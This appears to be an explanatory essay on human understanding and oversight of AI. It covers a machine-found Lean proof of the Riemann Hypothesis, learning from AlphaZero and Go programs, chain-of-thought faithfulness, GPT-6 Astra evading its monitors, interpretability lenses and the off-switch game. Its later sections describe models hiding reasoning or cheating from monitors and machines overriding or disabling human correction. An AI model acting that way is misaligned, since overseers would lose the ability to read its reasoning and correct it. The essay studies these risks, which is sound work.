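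On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and also covered a more general version of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, expresses full confidence that the proof is correct.

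That confidence rests on several separate checks, the first of which is that the theorem is stated correctly. Its formal statement is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It was written for an earlier project, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so nobody shaped it to suit this proof. Two independent programs compared it with the theorem Alpöge had proved and found the two identical.

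Dozens of people then compiled the code, meaning Lean processed all of it without finding an error. Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these axioms treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. So the proof does not assume the hypothesis, or anything else that mathematicians would dispute.

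Lean's kernel might have contained a bug, so people also ran checkers written by other programmers. One of them, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two others come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers read an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. Rubinstein (2026) records his own successful checks at the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

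Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, which is uncomfortable because Claude had helped to write the proof. But the verdict on the proof came from the proof-checking programs, not from Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts these programs' fixed, literal rules with the statistical workings of a language model, and points out that kernels written in different languages are unlikely to share a bug. With so many people repeating the work, a serious mistake is very unlikely.

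### What people could learn from it

Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true but understood very little about why. Some had an idea of the strategy from Alpöge's four-page note, which Zvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, limiting the number of points on a curve. He constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at each point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated 50 times at every point, there can be at most 20 points.

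Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The new proof imitates one with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain, which is √*X* for a sum over the primes up to *X*. A sum up to a million would need 1,000 lifts. He thought this would astonish other mathematicians, but then asked, "what else could it be?" He had not predicted the step, but it made sense to him once he saw it.

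Alpöge said he was releasing the argument before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) identifies higher-rank automorphic forms, a large family of symmetric functions, as a particular weak point for him. HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the number theorist Alex Kontorovich, who expected that a proof the computer accepted would satisfy him. When he asked himself whether he understood it, he answered, "Not yet".

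Rubinstein began turning the proof into ordinary mathematics with the help of AI models from three companies. By 22 November, his guide had grown from 164 pages to 265. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, but that inequality still depends on thirteen assumptions that the guide does not prove outright. A reader could therefore follow the last part of the argument while taking the hardest part on trust.

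People usually understand a proof before they formalise it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes volunteers who formalised the prime number theorem with a "blueprint", a map of every statement and how it depends on the others. Each volunteer could see what their piece was for. Mathematicians had a complete formal version of the Riemann proof before anyone had made them a blueprint of it.

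### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a much shorter proof of the same theorems. According to Rubinstein, it has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. By the next day, the compact edition had passed all his checks, including those run by six kernels. These were all machine checks, so they do not show whether any mathematician had read the proof from beginning to end.

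A reader who spent ten seconds on each line and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 47,200 hours, or nearly 24 years, to read the original. The compact edition would take about 211 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

*Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a Lean version of the unit distance proof in 14,831 lines, while a separate version, made with a system called Aleph Prover, takes about 33,000. Both assume the same two earlier theorems.

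| Formal proof | Lines of Lean | Reading time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, *Beyond the Library* | 14,831 | 5 working days |
| Unit distance, Aleph Prover | about 33,000 | 11 working days |
| Riemann, compact edition | about 76,000 | 26 working days |
| Riemann, readable edition | about 300,000 | 104 working days |
| Riemann, original | about 17 million | 24 years |

These counts only roughly measure how much there is to read, because they depend on whether you include comments and blank lines and on how much programmers fit onto each line. At this pace, the readable edition would take four times as long to read as the compact one, but a mathematician might well learn more from a week of reading it.

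A formal proof is also much longer than the argument it represents. Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. People can explain the unit distance proof in a few pages, though the shorter Lean version has almost 15,000 lines. At the same ratio, the compact Riemann proof, which is about five times as long, would take a few dozen pages to explain. That estimate is probably far too low, since Rubinstein's unfinished guide is already 265 pages.

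Someone could read all 76,000 lines at this pace and still not grasp the proof. Ten seconds may be enough to see that a line follows from the one before, but a reader also needs to know which lines contain the main ideas, which are bookkeeping, and why anyone would have tried this route.

### Why the proofs were hard to understand

Length clearly made the original Riemann proof hard to understand, but the length had little to do with the mathematics. Rewriting the proof removed more than 99 per cent of its lines in five days without changing the theorems. People also write very long proofs. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians were already working through a rival draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI.

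Poor exposition was a separate problem. Alpöge released no ordinary paper with the Riemann proof, and readers of the Navier–Stokes manuscript can't count on Lean to support each step. Other mathematicians can sometimes improve a poor explanation. Phillip Engel wrote a note that streamlined and clarified an earlier proof of Alpöge's, and told Quanta Magazine that he had done all the computations he needed to convince himself. In the same article, the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid warned that although a formal proof was making people confident of the result, they had only just begun to digest Alpöge's argument.

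Some readers also lacked the necessary background, as Gowers did for the unit distance proof and Alpöge did for his own. A model that has learned from papers in every field can combine subjects that few people study together, such as geometry and class field theory in the unit distance proof. People can overcome this lack of background by studying or working in groups.

There is no good evidence so far that any of the three proofs depends on concepts that nobody could translate into human terms. The main ideas that mathematicians have identified all build on earlier human work. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are decades old, and so is the theory behind the series of number systems in the unit distance proof. The way the models combined these ideas surprised people.

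This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people recognise the familiar parts of a proof first. Anything alien would more likely be in the parts of the Riemann proof that nobody had yet explained. A language model that learned from human mathematics and wrote its proof using Mathlib's definitions is also unlikely to use alien concepts, though a different kind of machine might be more likely to. Alien concepts would become a more plausible explanation if experts had a short, well-organised proof and several years to study it, and still could only check the steps.

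### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

Mathematicians have argued about computer proofs and human understanding since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand configurations and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the theorem depended partly on experiment because nobody could read through and check the whole proof. The mathematician William Thurston later suggested instead that people did not seriously doubt the result but wanted to understand why it was true.

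Formal checking has largely resolved Tymoczko's worry about errors but has done nothing to address Thurston's worry about human understanding. The Riemann proof made Thurston's problem worse in one way, because Alpöge released it before he had mastered all the mathematics behind it. Appel and Haken, by contrast, could explain their whole strategy and left only the individual cases to the computer.

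For some purposes, it is enough to know that a theorem is true. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers on what follows if the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Those consequences are now established, and someone can use one to justify a calculation without understanding theta lifts.

But mathematicians also wanted a proof for the ideas in it. In March, Tao said people prized such problems partly because they expected a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a connection between distant fields. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, in which mathematicians set out the values they want to preserve, says proofs should give people understanding as well as certainty. The unit distance proof met that standard within days. As Understanding AI reported, nobody could yet say whether the Riemann proof contained ideas that would help elsewhere.

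Even if a computer has checked a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, expects the route from the announcement to real understanding to be "long and difficult".

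## Can people learn from a stronger machine, or read its thinking?

The mathematicians who judged the Riemann proof had studied it for only a few days. Chess and Go players have spent years studying programs that are far better than any person, so board games are better evidence of how much people can learn from a stronger machine.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network. People and the program had therefore reached some of the same ideas separately. This result left open whether AlphaZero also had ideas that people lacked, and whether people could learn them.

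### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They first worked out where in the network to look. Each layer turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers fed in positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in which the numbers varied. In layer 19 they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. A direction is only a rough stand-in for a concept, but the difference suggested that this layer might hold something missing from human chess.

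The researchers then looked for the concepts themselves. Before each move, AlphaZero examines many possible continuations and picks one. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each number in the layer. A position whose numbers are *z* gets the score *v* · *z*, which is each number multiplied by its weight, all added together. They searched for weights that, at every step, scored the chosen continuation at least as high as the rejected ones. They also kept the weights as small as possible, so that most were zero.

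Suppose a layer has only three numbers, which are (2, 5, 1) in the chosen continuation and (2, 3, 4) in a rejected one. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the others gives scores of 5 and 3. The second number alone separates the two continuations, so it may reflect the reason for the choice.

This method produces many useless or familiar concepts. To remove them, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remainder. At these rates, 24 of every 1,000 candidates would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would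 pass both.

Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The fourth player's reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong. Either way, the four players together improved from 25 per cent to about 47 per cent.

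In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could give up the queen (worth 9 points on the usual scale) for a knight and a bishop (worth 6 together) and still have the better position. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

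Using an idea in a new position is a sign of having grasped it, which checking the program's answers would not require. But the grandmasters may not have been able to say what they had learned. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what some of the positions illustrating a concept had in common.

The study is too small to show how much people in general could learn. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, though, those rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. The study also had no comparison group that tried the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may partly have primed the players to look for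 strange moves, though players this strong already do that routinely.

The filters also limit what we can infer, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker program had already learned. Some of the discarded concepts may have been good but much harder to teach.

### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from many more people. After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). Professionals then began to study with programs of the same kind.

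*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) evaluated more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It compared each move with the one chosen by KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the human's gave 52 per cent, the human move lost 3 points and scored 97 out of 100.

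The quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. *Computers and chess masters* reports a separate study that found a gain of more than half a percentage point per move within a year of a free program's release in early 2017. The gain levelled off at two points per move in less than two years, and these gains add up over a game. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

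To test whether players had simply memorised the program's moves, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found that the remaining moves had improved too. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, even though 99 per cent of games had by move 21 reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before. This is good evidence against memorising whole openings, but weaker evidence against memorising parts of them, because a new position can still contain a familiar pattern in one corner.

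Players also became better at inventing moves. Before 2016, moves that took a game into a new sequence were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.12, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points.

KataGo's evaluations may favor players who studied similar programs and learned to play the moves it rates highly. But those moves win games, and other evidence suggests that access to the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

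AI changed people's style of play less than Ke Jie's remark suggests. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had disrupted people's choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly.

### When a machine's idea outlasts the machine

People can also pass on what they learn from a machine to others who never saw it play. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,155 people. Each participant made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400, but people tend to avoid losses.

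The researchers arranged the players in groups of five generations, with eight players in each generation. Fifteen groups contained only people, and the other fifteen each included three machine players in the first generation. From the second generation on, players could choose a player from the previous generation to learn from. They saw the candidates' average scores but weren't told which were machines.

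Only 1 of the 600 people in the human-only groups discovered the best strategy. In 9 of the 15 mixed groups, people in every generation used it, long after the machines had gone. In the other six, it spread to people at first but then died out. In each later generation of the mixed groups, 30 to 50 per cent of people described the strategy in writing, which means many were doing more than copying moves.

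Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's idea will last among people if they would rarely find it themselves, can easily learn it and can see that it works. Their task met all three conditions by design. They contrast it with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person. Biologists use its predictions but have not yet gained new intuitions from it about how proteins fold.

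### Learning ideas without keeping up

Go players improved, but they did not catch up with the programs. Beheim puts every human player below an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the two ratings are comparable, a human rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600.

Schut and colleagues explain part of the reason by distinguishing a machine's knowledge from its computing power. People may be able to learn the idea behind a queen sacrifice, but not how to examine thousands of continuations before each move. A grandmaster who knew every idea in AlphaZero could still lose to it, and might need a computer to tell whether a particular sacrifice was sound.

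An overseer has the same problem. Learning a machine's general ideas might help them understand the kinds of plans it tends to make, but to approve a particular plan, they need to know how the machine reached it.

### Reading a chain of thought

The chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, is the easiest record to read. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each word. On a long problem, it can get further by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, as a person does with a long sum. When the model needs this text to solve a problem, the text is part of its reasoning, and a reader may catch a mistake or a bad intention early. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says monitoring this text has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour in its models.

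Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the steps in the text match the process that produced the answer. One test is to influence the answer and see whether the text mentions the influence. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options in a multiple-choice question. Either change could alter a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning.

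Suppose a hint changes a model's answers to 40 questions, and its written reasoning mentions the hint for 10 of them. An overseer reading the reasoning for one of the other 30 might find a sensible argument about chemistry and have no reason to suspect that a hint changed the answer.

Newer models do better on this test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave it to three reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length. These models were much more reliable than ordinary models, including GPT-4o, at describing the hints that influenced them. But the questions were artificial, and describing a hint is only one part of being faithful.

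Models can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats it as a warning sign when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. The study found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

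Another test is to insert mistakes into a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. If the model gives the same answer despite a mistake in a crucial step, it probably did not depend on that step. The results varied greatly between tasks, and on most of them the larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

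This may not conflict with Chua and Evans's result, because they tested a later kind of model and measured something else. But it suggests that a more capable model can solve more problems without writing anything down, and on those problems the text may have little to do with the answer. A chain of thought therefore deserves the most trust when the task is hard for the model that wrote it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that separates the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning from its monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can use the text to detect what matters. A model can seem faithful but remain hard to monitor if it omits a key factor.

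### Unreadable text and text written for the reader

A chain of thought can also become hard to read. In reinforcement learning, engineers reward a model for correct answers, which doesn't directly encourage it to write its reasoning clearly. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek found that R1-Zero, a model it had trained mainly this way, often produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed several languages. For its next model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

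Rewarding a model for how its text reads creates the opposite problem, because the model may learn to write what its readers want to see. Chua and Evans found some evidence that reward models, which score a model's responses during training, make those responses less faithful. If trainers penalise a model whenever it writes about cheating, it could learn to stop cheating or just to stop writing about it, and an overseer couldn't tell which from the text.

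So engineers can't solve the problem just by rewarding text that looks clear and honest. To reward honesty, they would already need to know what the model was doing, which is what they wanted to learn from the text.

### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026 this was a problem for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent for this control and Sol 16.1 per cent. According to The Stack, the more detailed safety document shows that monitorability fell at most lengths of output.

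When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded, but that doesn't show how it usually behaves. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but a model that reveals less in its chain of thought might also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour, to the extent that the flags depend on that text.

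OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside text that seemed to be about something else, so it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the idea that a model has to write more when a problem is harder. Still, OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

Design changes could weaken the link between how hard a problem is and how much a model writes while solving it. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can send information through the same layers several times before producing a word. This lets a model do more work without writing any of it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI and going further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, former OpenAI researcher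 Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that, as Gizmodo notes, called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

A chain of thought can let people follow an argument step by step, but they need other evidence that the model's answer came from the steps it wrote.

### Reading internal states

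Researchers can look for that evidence inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) describes a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it writes them.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when you slightly change each input. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures how an internal state affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Suppose nudging the internal state in one direction raises the chance that the model will later write "spider" by 0.2 percentage points in one text and 0.4 in another. The average effect is 0.3 points, and if it persists across many more texts, researchers can link that direction to spiders.

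Averaging over many texts matters because a push might affect a word in a single text for some accidental reason. A direction that raises the probability of "spider" in many different texts is more likely to represent the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that these representations act like a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, a small part of what the human brain is processing becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest goes on automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can describe a mental image but has no access to the processes that control their posture. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary on the work by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, locates the reportable part in a band of the model's middle layers.

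Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which outsiders can inspect. It also notes that the result doesn't settle whether a model has experiences. Overseers can use the lens without settling that question.

The lens could help people check a chain of thought. If a model's text discussed only a patient's symptoms while the lens repeatedly picked up concepts related to cost, an overseer would have a reason to investigate. The overseer still wouldn't know what role cost played, because the lens lists concepts without showing how the model used them. The model might have chosen the cheapest treatment, or it might have considered the price and decided to ignore it.

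The lens also misses most of a model's processing, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as automatic and never available for report. Some of it is probably routine, such as keeping track of grammar, but a process can influence a decision without being reportable. People recognise faces automatically, for example, and their judgement of a face can affect whom they trust.

A method that finds concepts through words may also miss concepts that have no word. This could matter because grandmasters seemed to learn some of AlphaZero's chess ideas even though nobody could describe them well. For alien concepts, the lens might give only the nearest familiar word, which an overseer could mistake for the whole idea.

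### New words and machine teachers

Schut and colleagues say that a truly new concept may need a new term, because any description in existing words will make it sound like something people already know. They avoided this problem by using puzzles instead of descriptions. One of them, Been Kim of Google DeepMind, has also argued for trying to solve the problem directly.

In a 2025 position paper, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim proposed that people and models develop new words together. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but precise enough to be informative. As a first test, they trained a model on an invented word for the length of a response, then used the word to control how much the model wrote. Another invented word produced more varied answers. In both cases, the model learned something that people already understood. The tests show that a new word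 can give people more control over a model, but not that people can learn one of the model's own concepts this way.

Kim and other colleagues have also suggested that models teach people through conversation. A model would estimate what a person already understood, use that to explain the next idea and adjust the lesson as the person asked questions. The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions but couldn't ask why their own moves were worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future players try their moves against the program to find out.

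If this works, it could help people understand more than they would by reading a finished answer. But Kim and her colleagues acknowledge that it may be unsuitable for high-stakes safety work with a model that might be deceptive, because a deceptive model could give a clear and satisfying lesson that left out the dangerous part.

A student's success on new problems would show that the lesson contained something useful, but only if the teacher did not also decide which answers were right. People can test a chess lesson by playing out the game and seeing who wins, but they would need another test for a plan to reorganise a hospital or an economy.

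## What can oversight rest on if machines stay close to our level?

If machines stay close to our level, experts could check a machine's plan themselves without having to ask the machine whether it is sound. They could follow the argument, try it on cases where they already know the answer, and find any step that fails. They would need time and training, but the work would involve only concepts that humans can form.

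People could also learn from disagreeing with such a machine. Suppose a human reviewer and a machine each catch 80 per cent of the serious errors in a design. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of the errors. Two copies of the machine with the same blind spots would still miss 20 per cent. So a person who is no better than the machine can improve a review a great deal if they make different mistakes.

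### Institutions for supervising experts

People already supervise experts who know more than they do. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the institutions for this assume "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of supervisors and experts. Few politicians could set interest rates well, for example, but with help from staff economists they can compare inflation with the central bank's target, question the bankers about their decisions and replace the bank's leaders. These checks are partly independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer for its results.

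Another approach is to let the expert advise while someone else decides. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but could not let a score determine a sentence. The program's developer kept its workings secret, but a judge could still weigh the rest of the case. The rule protects a defendant only if the judge does weigh it.

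Time limits on authority also help. Rome's Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days, having dealt with a military crisis. Rost attributes the success of such appointments partly to the dictator's limited advantage over everyone else, who could punish him if he stayed on. People could give a machine authority that lapses unless they renew it.

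A track record would help them decide whether to renew it. A machine that seriously fails on 1 per cent of tasks would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a serious failure. Doing so is therefore good evidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, but only for similar tasks and only if the machine behaves the same way when the stakes are higher.

A machine close to our level could still be dishonest. American regulators examined Bernard Madoff's investment firm several times before his fraud collapsed in 2008. They could have caught him without being cleverer than he was, by asking independent parties whether his trades had taken place. An overseer can often check a machine of similar ability in the same way, by repeating an experiment or looking at the original data instead of the machine's summary.

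### More work than people can read

Checks like these take time, and even an honest machine of ordinary ability could produce more than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where this happened. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal to double engineers' productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews.

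The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each one's monthly output before and after starting. They subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed, which removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Average output per active developer, which also reflects company-wide trends, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month.

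The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and the company moved much of the work to automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |

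Before the change, people commented on about 39 of every 100 pull requests and left 61 without comments. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and people commented on about 65 and left 245 without comments. So people were doing more careful reviewing than before, but the number of pull requests without comments had quadrupled.

The quality of the code did not visibly decline. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that nobody notices for months. The data also come from a single company with generous AI budgets, which did not assign the tools at random. The review figures only describe what happened over time, so they can't show how much of the change AI caused. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and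 Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) do suggest that a growing backlog of pull requests can push teams into using AI reviewers.

Something similar is happening in public projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that the number of human comments per thousand lines of code from leading open-source AI developers had fallen sharply. By June 2026, it was 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and 46 per cent for other changes. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that machines reviewing other machines' code is still the exception in public projects but is growing quickly.

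Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight long before machines produce anything that experts can't understand. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of work at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people can't explain it, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it.

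Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of a company's projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99 per cent chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if only 5 per cent would. The audits are therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one dangerous project. No leading AI company has tried such audits.

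### When would a machine let us stop it?

Finding a machine's mistake is of little use if the machine won't let anyone correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used a simple model to test whether a machine with the same aims as its overseers would always accept correction.

A machine is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The person knows *U*, but the machine can only estimate it. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and wait. A rational person lets the machine go ahead if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative. By waiting, the machine keeps all the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. If the person switches it off, the machine learns that the action would have done harm, so a machine that wants to help has no reason to disable the switch.

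This reasoning depends on the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is likely to press the switch for no good reason.

A simplified case shows how good the person's judgement has to be. Suppose an action is worth +*v* with probability *p* > 1/2 and −*v* otherwise. If the machine acts alone, the expected value is *pv* − (1 − *p*)*v*, or (2*p* − 1)*v*.

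Suppose the machine defers to a person who judges wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead with probability *p*(1 − *e*), and a bad one with probability (1 − *p*)*e*. The expected value is *p*(1 − *e*)*v* − (1 − *p*)*ev*, which simplifies to (*p* − *e*)*v*. Deferring is better when *p* − *e* is greater than 2*p* − 1, which means the person's error rate, *e*, must be lower than the machine's, 1 − *p*.

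| Machine's chance of being right (*p*) | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a person who is wrong 10% of the time | Deferring pays if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2*v* | 0.5*v* | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6*v* | 0.7*v* | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.9*v* | 0.85*v* | 0.05 |

If a machine defers to people only because their judgement is better, its reason to defer weakens as it improves, and disappears once its judgement equals theirs. For example, the same person is worth deferring to when the machine is right 60 or 80 per cent of the time, but not when it is right 95 per cent of the time, even though the person has not become any worse.

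The machine would still have a reason to listen to people. If it is 95 per cent sure that an action is good, and a person who is wrong 10 per cent of the time objects, its confidence should fall to about 68 per cent. It would go ahead despite the objection, because it would still think the action is probably good.

### What the threshold leaves out

This calculation assumes that gains and losses are the same size. If the harm from a bad action is ten times the benefit of a good one, a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time should defer whenever the person is wrong less than about 34 per cent of the time. The more harmful mistakes are, the more often the person can be wrong before the machine should stop deferring.

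It also assumes that the machine knows how reliable it and the person are. A machine that was right 60 per cent of the time but believed it was right 95 per cent of the time would ignore the person in the table and get 0.2*v* instead of 0.5*v*. It could also misjudge the person, since experiments show that models' ratings of people vary with the task and the wording. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that a machine with wrong beliefs about people's rationality or values can resist correction even in a system meant to make it defer.

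Engineers can't solve this by making a machine extremely unsure of what people want, because that would make it much less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the machine can learn what people want only from whether they press the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

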